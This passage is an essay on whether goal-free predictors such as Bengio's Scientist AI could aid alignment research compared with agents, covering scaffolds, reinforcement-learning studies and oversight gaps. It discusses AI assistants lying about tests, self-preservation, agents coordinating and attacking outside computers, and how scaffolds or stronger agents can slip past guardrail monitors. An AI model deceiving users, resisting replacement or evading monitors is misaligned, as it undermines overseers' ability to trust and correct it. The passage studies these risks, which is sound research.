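In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo responds by replacing curing cancer in turn with winning a chess game, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, so something other than its form must determine which tasks are dangerous. Other commenters suggest difficulty and contact with the real world. Ngo accepts that the argument probably holds for taking over the galaxy, but asks why it should also hold for alignment research. No one in the discussion offers a way to measure where tasks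 become dangerous.

The share of harmful plans also depends on the kind of output people request. If the oracle can only specify a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a plan for seizing power would need something like a swarm of tiny machines, which is much more complicated than a drug. If the oracle writes a program to run on a server, it can't treat the patient without first gaining some influence over people or equipment, so a harmful plan requires much less additional complexity. Alignment research needs both kinds of output. Choosing among 20 experiments in a sealed test environment leaves little room for harm, but people most want help with training code for a superintelligent agent, which leaves a great deal of room for it.

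The best reply on behalf of a predictor is that people can write the plans and use the predictor only to estimate what each would do. If they write ten plans and choose the one with the best predicted outcome, the search is weak and they can read every candidate. But if a program generates a billion plans and chooses the same way, the combined system is doing the kind of search that worries Yudkowsky, even if the predictor gives its most accurate estimate for each plan. The chosen plan may also be one whose outcome the predictor got badly wrong, because even rare errors will occur many times among a billion candidates. Keeping the list short avoids much of this danger, but then the chosen plan can be no better than the best one people thought of.

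### Systems that choose their own data and experiments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives an economic and a technical argument that agents will outperform tool AIs at the tasks those tools are built for.

The economic reason is that people mostly want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver wants to reach a destination, and good directions are a substitute for a self-driving car. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a share-trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. People can even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where teams of humans and computers compete, the human contribution was once valuable, but by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the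 wrong square.

The technical reason is that learning and inference involve choices, and systems that learn to make these choices perform better. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem, and which examples to learn from. It can request new examples, help to design other networks, and act in an environment and learn from what happens. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern argues that a model trained only on records of routine human behaviour will have large gaps, because the records don't show the worst mistakes, which people avoid.

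Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a model lies only when it estimates that the chance of being checked is below some level, and researchers want to find that level to within a tenth of a percentage point. They will need on the order of 1,000 tests if they test levels at random, but only about ten if they always test the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range.

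But this rule is ordinary binary search, which takes a few lines of code and has no goal in the sense that matters here. Gwern counts any such choice as a kind of agency. Many of his examples, including attention mechanisms and adaptive computing time, involve choices made within a calculation, not for their effect on the world. The predictor in Scientist AI could use them without becoming an agent. His examples count against it only when a system acts on the world and learns from the results. Consequence-invariant training does not reward the predictor for such results.

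Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares only ability, so a slightly weaker predictor could still be more useful if an agent's work took much longer to check.

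The essay itself says that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. Most of its examples date from the 2010s, before large language models showed how much a system could learn by predicting fixed text. This suggests a compromise in which a large predictor does most of the intellectual work and a small agent directs it. The whole system would still be an agent, but most of its ability would come from the predictor, which developers could train without rewarding it for results.

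The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler expects narrow services to compete successfully, but many of his services are agents with bounded tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that companies make AI agentic because their users want it, and that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. A laboratory could still use a predictor for its own safety research, where a mistake may do more harm than a delay, but it would have to pay for the predictor itself or find a sponsor, since most of the market's money would go into agents.

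### A worked task: why a model deceives its users

Suppose a coding assistant often tells users that it has tested their programs when it hasn't. Human raters may have rewarded confident reports during training, or the assistant may be unable to tell whether the tests ran. It may be imitating programmers who made the same claim, or it may have learned to win users' trust for some further purpose.

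The table shows how people could investigate with a predictor.

| Step | What the predictor contributes | Who or what directs the step | Is a goal-pursuing system needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 20,000 conversations | the probability that each contains a lie | a fixed rule | no |
| Propose explanations | further candidates, with probabilities | a person | no, though people may miss the right question |
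| Choose an experiment | the likely result under each explanation | arithmetic on a short list | no |
| Build and debug the experiment | the likely cause of each fault | a person, or an agent with a bounded task | no, but the work is slow without one |
| Interpret a surprising result | the probability that it comes from a bug | a person | no |
| Continue or drop a line of work | the chance that more work will pay off | a person who knows the whole project | no |
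| Find a fix that works on stronger agents | the chance that a proposed fix works | whoever searches for fixes | probably, if people can't think of a good candidate |

Choosing an experiment is fairly easy here. The developers could tell the assistant clearly that no tests have run. Its rate of lying should fall from 30 per cent to almost zero if it lied because it couldn't tell whether tests had run, but stay near 30 per cent if it had learned that confident reports earn rewards. A person can think of this test, and the predictor can forecast the results under the other two explanations.

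An agent would help most with debugging. If the experiment involves 600 small decisions and a person spends five minutes on each, debugging takes 50 hours even when the predictor's advice is good. An agent told to make the experiment run as specified could finish overnight. Its goal would be narrow, and people could check its work by rerunning its code on cases where they already know the answer.

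Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the whole study would take 400 hours without AI: 100 for sorting, 50 for explanations and choice of experiment, 200 for building, and 50 for the remaining decisions. A predictor might cut the sorting to 5 hours, the explanations and choice of experiment to 25, and the building to 150. The total would then be 230 hours, making the study about 1.7 times as fast as without AI. If a bounded coding agent does the building instead and people spend 20 hours checking it, the total falls to 100 hours, which is four times as fast as without AI. An agent that ran the whole study would save more time only if people could check all of its work in under 100 hours.

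That checking could be especially difficult for this question, because the agent might be based on the same model as the assistant, or on one trained in much the same way. If the assistant lies to win trust for some further purpose, the agent might have a similar purpose, which would give it a reason to favour a more innocent explanation. A predictor without goals would have no such reason. The predictor is most valuable for interpreting the evidence, while an agent is most valuable for the long practical work between those steps.

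This example supports only part of the argument that research requires agency. The whole study is directed at a goal, but in most steps a person supplies that goal. In the final step, the predictor can rank 12 possible fixes if the developers can think of them. But if none of the 12 would work on a much more capable agent, somebody has to search a much larger set for one that would, and the objections to strong searches apply. People can also direct work only if they understand it well enough to know what to ask next. The predictor therefore helps most with problems that human researchers could eventually have solved themselves.

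### Whether a goal in the scaffold has gone away

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may need some agency, for instance for creative thought, but they would put it in the scaffold, behind the guardrail. In the study of the lying assistant, a scaffold could request ten possible experiments, run the most informative one, record the result and repeat until one explanation reached 95 per cent probability, without anyone having to direct each step.

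This keeps the goal out of the predictor's weights and in code that auditors can read. In this example, auditors might notice that the scaffold could reach 95 per cent by not recording results that disagree with the leading explanation. They could then require it to record every result, limit it to 200 experiments, and have a person approve any that affect real users.

But someone who can read the system's goal may still not know what it will do to achieve it. The code can be simple, as in Tallinn's "master" program, while the steps depend on everything the predictor has learned about the world. Yudkowsky likewise told Ngo that a planner that only describes plans is one line of code away from a system that carries them out.

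Another reason for concern follows from the safety argument by Bengio and colleagues. They say that a system can reliably reach an outcome that is very unlikely to happen by chance only if it gets a signal of how close it is. Consequence-invariant training doesn't give the predictor that signal, but a scaffold with a goal supplies it during use. The whole system can therefore reach difficult outcomes, including harmful ones that its developers didn't intend. The predictor can act as a guardrail at each step, but if the scaffold tries thousands of steps and keeps the best one that passes, it is also searching for steps that the guardrail passes by mistake.

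When developers specify the goal in the scaffold, they no longer have to discover the helper's hidden goals, but they still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue and limit how hard the scaffold searches for ways to achieve it. This is a substantial improvement over an agent that learned its goals through reward. It is also faster than having people ask the predictor one question at a time, though it introduces a new risk.

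Anyone with access to the predictor could also replace the goal with a worse one. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that this is hardly a reason to reject tool AI in particular, because people could probably use any method for building aligned AGI to build misaligned agents too.

Developers could also use the scaffold's records to reward the predictor for suggestions that led to successful studies. This would violate consequence invariance and could put the goal back into the predictor's weights. But it would probably make the whole system faster, and Gwern's economic argument implies that companies would be under pressure to do it.

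## What agency adds, and whether it appears unasked

Experiments can partly settle whether a helper without goals would be too weak. The more a system's ability comes from acting in a loop and training on results, rather than from learning to predict text, the more developers lose by leaving goals out, and the stronger Gwern's argument that agents will outperform tools becomes. Developers also need to know whether a system will develop goals that nobody gave it.

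### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only the code around it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and varied how many times it could search. On 100 questions that required comparing two things, the model got almost nothing right without searching. With up to five searches per attempt, it answered 82 correctly at least once in 64 attempts. Nearly all the gain came from the first two searches.

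Much of this gain comes from access to information, which a helper without goals could also have. A person could type the searches, or simple code could look up both things named in the question. Agency matters a little more for another set of questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, because the second search depends on the result of the first. The model solved 77 of 100 of these, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing searches from that of having the information.

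ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, requires more independence. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

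The two scores come from different scaffolds, or harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that less is lost. ARC Prize ran both with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
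|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The better runs were also cheaper.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it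 wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the settings it was recommending, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest a similar effect.

The weights still matter a great deal. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. Some news reports compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of a better scaffold.

Both comparisons are between agents, one of which has a much better memory, because both harnesses put Astra in a loop where it chooses actions in order to win. To compare an agent with a non-agent, a person would have to play the games while a model only estimated what each move would do. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and a predictor could help with the modelling. Astra's scores don't measure how well a person with that help would play.

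Scientist AI may face a practical problem because its predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its scaffold could save written notes and include them in the next query, but Astra did much worse when it had to rely on notes. This may be partly because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. A predictor that had always worked from notes might lose less performance.

### Whether reward training creates new abilities

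Developers now train most leading models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If this training mainly makes existing abilities easier to draw out, a model trained only to predict text already has most of the abilities a helper needs. If it creates new abilities, a model trained without it will lack more of what a helper needs.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. They ran similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning, mostly starting from models that already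 followed instructions.

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would solve, on average, 96 per cent of the test and the trained model only 50 per cent.

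With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model produced valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. The reward-trained model did so for 23 out of 25.

Two results from 2026 agree with theirs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the success rate over 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points across five models.

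There is a mathematical reason to expect this. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains, developers often reward a model while penalising it for moving away from its original probabilities. If p₀ is the original probability of an answer y, R is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β).

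If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that originally answered correctly once in 1,000 attempts will then do so 96 per cent of the time. A model that originally answered correctly once in a trillion attempts will still do so only about once in 45 million.

A further difficulty in real training is that the hardest problems contribute very little. A common method has the model try a problem several times and strengthens whatever distinguishes the successes from the failures. Cai and colleagues point out that if every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the reward. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail every attempt in a group of eight more than 99 per cent of the time.

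### Evidence for genuinely new abilities

The 2025 paper ProRL argued that sufficiently long reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this kind of claim in an artificial setting where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for expanding letters into strings and contracting strings back into letters. They then gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter, and rewarded it only for a correctly formatted solution that ended in the right letter.

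The model could write only 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems. Over 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into valid shortcuts that nobody had shown it. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could go directly from "bae" to "a".

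This is good evidence that reward can produce a procedure the base model almost never used. But the length limit made the problems hard, and the shortcuts compressed steps the model already knew, which is closer to learning to skip steps than to discovering a new kind of reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits, so the result isn't confined to their artificial grammar.

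The evidence from agents is less clear. Zhai and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to use the search tool. On questions that required one search to build on another, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of ability. But if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22 per cent of the time. The base model may also have been unlucky, since a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 53 per cent chance of failing 64 times in a row. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted probability towards strategies the model already had.

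The same study found a clearer difference between reward and imitation. Another copy of the model learned from expert solutions to the same 200 training problems. The reward-trained copy solved nine of the linked-search questions that the imitating copy missed, and missed only one that the imitating copy solved. The imitating copy's searches had also become much less varied. A developer who wants a good predictor therefore can't assume that training it on expert work will substitute for training it with reward.

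*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the better of the agent's two attempts scored higher than the best of the base model's 16. The report presents this as evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts is a small number, since base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

Differences between starting models explain some of the disagreement. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a model that already produces whole solutions occasionally, one that has the component skills but can't combine them, and one that lacks some of the skills. In the first case, reward amplifies the whole solutions. In experiments on three small models, Qu found that having all the component skills was sometimes not enough, because the model never produced a complete solution for the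 reward to strengthen. A modest number of worked examples fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning built new combinations when a model had the component skills, and otherwise only amplified what the model could already do.

Cai and colleagues used worked examples in a similar way. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or beyond the limit of a model's ability, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Success over 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models. Some of this improvement came from the stronger model's solutions rather than reinforcement learning.

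### What a helper would lose without reward

Whether a helper needs reward training depends partly on how easily people can check its work. A base model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If the problem is to write a program that passes certain tests, ordinary code can find the successful attempt, and the laboratory pays only for extra computing. If the problem is to propose a way of aligning a stronger agent, an expert who needed an hour to judge each proposal would spend 128 hours and might still choose a bad one that looked convincing.

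Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is also a poor proxy for agency. It rewards a model for reaching a predetermined answer that nothing it writes can change. The model learns to choose steps that lead to that answer, but only within its own working. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewards that would give Scientist AI's predictor a preference about the future state of the world, and checking answers against a fixed list doesn't obviously create such a preference. A helper without goals might therefore be able to use some of this training.

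An AI system without goals could not use training that rewards results on long practical tasks, such as getting an experiment to work. Critics expect agency to matter most on these tasks, and experiments on small models and short problems provide little evidence about them. Those experiments do weaken the idea that prediction leaves out nearly everything valuable, since repeated attempts often revealed abilities in base models that a single attempt would have missed.

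### How goals could arise by accident

The most discussed mechanism is mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that does its own optimising. Suppose developers train a network to give the shortest route between any two of 1,000 towns. The network could memorise an answer for each of the 999,000 possible journeys, or it could use much less of its capacity by learning the road map and a method of searching it. If training favoured the search, the finished network would contain an optimiser that no programmer had written. That optimiser might also optimise the wrong thing. If the shortest route in the training maps always passed through the fewest towns, the network might learn to minimise the number of towns, and nobody would notice until it was given a map where the shortest route passed through more towns than another route.

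The example also gives some support to the broader hypothesis of "convergent rationality", because searching for means to an end is a compact way to handle many different cases. (*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* credits the name to the researcher David Krueger.) But the route network searches in order to compute an answer, and has no tendency to choose answers for their effects, such as whether anybody drives to the destination.

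Natural selection, the usual historical example, is a better guide to reinforcement learning on practical tasks than to training on fixed text. Evolution selected organisms by the effects of their behaviour, and reinforcement learning on practical tasks selects models in a similar way. Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for influencing events. The model might still learn to plan in order to predict people who plan, but it would have to start using that ability to choose its own outputs to become an agent.

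That argument is about what training rewards, which may differ from what a network learns. To find out, researchers would have to compare models trained only to predict with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, and check whether either kind pursues goals.

### Predicting and acting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of this kind, tested the base models Llama 2 and OLMo against assistants that developers had made from them using reinforcement learning from human feedback. It measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. On nine collections of text, the assistants predicted worse than the base models, even when the text was conversations with assistants, which they had been trained to produce. The assistants remained worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds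 of model further on the same text.

The assistants were much better at predicting their own writing. Li and colleagues asked for 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found that an assistant's responses to the same prompt often repeated the same phrases in the same order. On average, the most common sequence of ten words or word parts appeared in 60 of the 100 responses. Base models did this much less. They call the repeated phrases an "implicit blueprint", a kind of outline that lets the assistant stay coherent over a long answer.

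Li and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict, from a model's internal activations, the words it would write one, two or three places after the next word. The predictions were better for the assistant, which may mean it was planning ahead. The difference could also arise because repetitive writing is easier to predict, and they accept that this explains at least some of it.

Li and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental, because a model that acts over many steps has to make its own future behaviour predictable, while one that predicts has to keep track of everything that might happen. They propose combining separate models for the two tasks. If they are right, training an assistant to act might make it a worse forecaster as well as a less trustworthy one, which would strengthen the case for a helper without goals.

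Newer work makes a fundamental trade-off look less likely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict how computer environments would respond to actions. Its accuracy on one set of tasks rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, and it also became better at acting in such environments. In one case, it correctly predicted that changing one mail-server setting wouldn't fix a fault, so it changed a different one. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always damage prediction, and its effect depends a lot on which behaviour is rewarded.

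This result is mixed for the safety of predictors. It shows that practice at predicting can make a model a better agent once somebody gives it a task, so a very good predictor is more dangerous in a scaffold. It doesn't show that the practice gives the model a task of its own. Li and colleagues didn't test whether it does either, since neither their base models nor their assistants had anything to gain.

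### Bengio's explanation of recent misbehaviour

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computers, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* proposed a set of hypotheses about how the way developers train agents could lead to such behavior. He uses "seeks" to describe a system that behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, whether or not it has any experiences.

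He identifies four sources of goals. The first is learning to imitate human writing, because the people who wrote it had goals. The other three are kinds of reinforcement learning that come afterwards. One rewards private reasoning that leads to correct answers. Another, agentic training, rewards completing tasks with tools or with other people. The last rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that an AI system predicts they would approve of.

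These sources would explain different kinds of misbehaviour. Flattery follows from training on approval, because people often prefer to hear they are right. Self-preservation could come from agentic training, since a system has to keep running to finish most tasks. It could also come from human writing, where it is a common theme. Agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate and cooperate, even if nobody told them to. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more serious as models grow, because a larger model with more training will be better at finding ways to reach its goals.

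The explanation fits the incidents, but we can't tell from them how much each source contributed, because the agents involved had learned from both human writing and rewards. So had most of the assistants in the studies of deception and self-preservation that Bengio and colleagues cite elsewhere. If the goals come mainly from reward, a model trained only to predict text would already be fairly safe. If they come largely from imitation, it would not be, and developers would also need something like Scientist AI's contextualization.

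Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the same model at different stages of training. If self-preservation comes from imitation, it should already appear in the base model and weaken when developers remove stories about it from the training text. If it comes from reward, it should be rare in the base model and become more common as reinforcement learning continues. However, a base model asked to continue a story about a robot facing shutdown may write that the robot resists simply because that is what happens in such stories, so its output needs careful interpretation.

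### Comparing agents and predictors on research

Two experiments would provide much better evidence on these disputes. One would compare how agentic and non-agentic systems built from the same base model perform on research tasks. Developers would train one copy further by reward on long tasks and spend the same amount of computing on training the other to predict. They would then have each copy answer a researcher's questions in one condition and run in a loop with tools in another. The table gives invented results for 100 small studies in each condition.

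| Further training | Studies completed when it only answers questions | Studies completed in a loop with tools |
|---|---|---|
| prediction | 30 | 50 |
| reward for results | 35 | 70 |

If these were the results, the loop would account for much of the agent's advantage. A laboratory could complete 50 of the 70 studies using a model without reward training, as long as it could make the scaffold's goal safe. If the prediction-trained model completed only 32 studies in the loop, critics would be right that useful agency has to be trained into the weights. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 would belong in the bottom right of this table, so they can't show how much of the advantage comes from the loop.

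The researchers would need the same number of hours per study in every condition, including time for checking. Otherwise, the agent would get credit for work that nobody had verified. The judges should know the unpublished answers to some of the studies, so that they can recognise a convincing mistake. With 100 studies in each condition, a gap of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, but a gap of five would be weak evidence of a real difference. The prediction-trained model might start at a disadvantage, because developers have put far more effort into improving reward training than into its alternatives.

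### Giving a predictor something to gain

The other experiment would give a predictor a chance to raise its score by influencing events. The bank-run example would work well, because an honest forecaster could publish 10 or 90 per cent, while one trying to maximise its score would publish 100. Researchers could build many similar simulated cases and test whether a predictor trained only on past records tends towards the higher-scoring forecasts.

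Researchers would need to compare the predictor with a forecaster that they had deliberately rewarded for its score after publication. That forecaster ought to learn to influence outcomes, so if the test failed to catch it, a clean result for the predictor would not be evidence of anything. They should also reverse some of the cases, so that the forecaster could score higher by preventing a bank run. If a predictor exaggerates the risk in both versions, it is probably just wrong about banks, but if its error changes direction with the reward, it is steering the outcome.

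A system might have goals other than better scores, such as self-preservation. To test for this, researchers could repeatedly ask a predictor how likely a new model is to outperform it, giving it the same evidence each time. In half the cases, they would add that they will replace the predictor if its answer is above 50 per cent. The researchers' plans don't affect the new model's ability, so an honest predictor should give the same answer either way.

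A null result from a small model would be weak evidence about a large one, which might notice opportunities the small one missed or recognise that it was being tested. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment as models grew and watch for a trend. They could also run it on two predictors of the same size, one trained on ordinary text and the other on contextualized records. If the predictor trained on ordinary text lowered its estimate when its own replacement was at stake and the one trained on contextualized records did not, that would be direct evidence that contextualization keeps human drives out of a model.

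## The objection that agents will be more powerful than their helpers

A predictor without goals may be useful for research but still much weaker than the best agents of its time, because its developers gave up some of the training that makes agents strong. The objection is that helpers without goals would matter only if agents were not the most powerful systems, and that agents probably will be the most powerful.

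This objection could be about ability or timing. The worry about ability is that a weak helper can't judge a strong agent's work or predict what it will do, however honest the helper is. Alternatively, developers might build the dangerous agent before the helper is good enough to contribute. Either problem can occur without the other. One laboratory might have a weak helper for ten years and still be unable to check its new agent, while another might get an excellent helper a year after losing control of its agent.

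### If systems without goals were the strongest

If the most capable systems had no goals, they would be very good at checking agents, but people would have less reason to build agents at all. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against agents as an approach to aligned transformative ai*, says that agents don't seem strictly necessary for transformative AI.

A helper without goals seems useful only if agents are powerful enough to be worth building but too weak to defeat it. People may not need agents if the helper is more powerful than any of them, and the helper may be useless if agents are much more powerful than it is.

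The range is wider than this, because people build agents for convenience as well as ability. Bengio and colleagues also expect that society may deploy powerful agents "whether or not we believe it is prudent". So even if the strongest systems had no goals, there could still be many weaker agents, and the helper would be well placed to check them.

Being better at some tasks also doesn't make an agent better at all of them. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as an advance that didn't require an agent. Similarly, an agent might be far better than a predictor at running a laboratory but no better at estimating whether an experiment is dangerous, which is what a guardrail needs to do well.

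Developers could also keep the gap small by building the agent from the helper. Bengio and colleagues suspect that strong guarantees would require limits on the agent's design, and suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place. The agent would then get its understanding of the world from the same kind of predictor that checks its actions. This wouldn't help with agents from companies that used another design, and those agents may be the most dangerous.

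### Checking and producing

A helper doesn't have to be as powerful as an agent if it can recognise good work that it couldn't have produced. Someone who could never write a timetable for 500 trains can still check whether it puts two trains on the same piece of track at the same time.

Language models have some of this advantage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on programming and logic problems. The stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems themselves, but were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time about whether a proposed solution was correct. Part of this difference comes from guessing, which succeeds much more often on a yes-or-no question than on a problem that needs a full solution.

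The advantage may also be smaller for safety. Someone checking a timetable has to look for a few known kinds of failure, whereas someone certifying a program as harmless has to rule out every kind of harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe or dangerous.

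Bengio wants a monitor that has no goals and is as capable as the agent, so he does not rely on checking being easier. TRT World quotes him as saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. His reason, given in the 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, is that the monitors companies now use are weak and that very powerful agents will eventually overrun them.

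He thinks this is possible because predicting harm requires only a good understanding of consequences. If he is right, matching the agent depends mainly on spending enough on training. But if a system has to act in the world to gain that understanding, then by his own standard, a guardrail without goals would be inadequate for the strongest agents. So the disagreement about ability is largely about how much a system can learn without acting.

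### What a gap costs

The Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, shows how quickly a helper's chances fall as the gap grows. If the agent's rating is D points above the helper's, the helper wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Here, winning means rejecting a harmful plan that the agent presents as safe. Every 400 points multiplies the odds against the helper by ten. At a gap of 400 points, the odds are ten to one, so the helper wins about 9 per cent of the time. If checking is so much easier than producing that it is worth 300 points, the effective gap is only 100, and the helper wins about 36 per cent of the time. (The 300 points are invented.)

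| Gap in ability | Helper wins, no checking advantage | Helper wins, checking worth 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 85% |
| 200 | 24% | 64% |
| 400 | 9% | 36% |
| 800 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Whether a 36 per cent catch rate is good enough depends on how many chances the helper gets to catch the agent. If one harmful plan could cause a catastrophe, a guardrail that misses 64 per cent of them is nearly useless. To catch 99 per cent at a gap of 400 points, the helper would need an advantage of almost 1,200 points from checking. The helper does much better if the agent needs ten harmful steps and its developers shut it down the first time they catch it. If the helper's chances at each step are independent, the agent gets through all ten only about 1 per cent of the time, and even a helper that catches 9 per cent of the steps would stop the agent 61 per cent of the time. But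 if the helper misses steps because it doesn't understand the plan, it may well miss all ten.

A gap in general ability doesn't always produce the same gap at a particular task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent has to stop between 17 and 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so a player who goes first and knows this can beat any opponent. When Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game, more capable models did better until they found the winning strategy, after which extra ability made no difference.

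If some part of overseeing an agent can be done perfectly with limited intelligence, a helper could do it even if the agent were far more intelligent. Checking a formal proof is probably one such part. Judging whether a long plan will harm people is probably not, because understanding the world better always seems to help.

### Improving on human researchers

Bengio's standard applies to a guardrail, which has to judge an agent's actions as they happen. A research helper can be much weaker than the agent and still be valuable, because it only has to improve on what human researchers would do without it. Suppose researchers working alone are 600 points below an agent, and checking its plans gives them a 300-point advantage. They would catch about 15 per cent of its harmful plans. If a helper raised them to 400 points below the agent, with the same advantage from checking, they would catch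 about 36 per cent, though they would still miss most of the harmful plans.

Research can also begin before the agent exists. A helper that suggests a training method in 2028 faces no opponent trying to mislead it, and people can spend months testing the suggestion. Their findings may also hold for an agent more intelligent than they are. For example, a mathematician can use a cipher that a much better mathematician can't break.

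No one has found an alignment method as dependable as a good cipher. If researchers and their helper can test a method only on weak agents, they still have to predict whether it will work on strong ones. A research helper therefore doesn't have to compete with the agent, but understanding the agent is still difficult. The helper could easily speed up alignment research without settling whether a method will work on strong agents.

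### Help that accumulates

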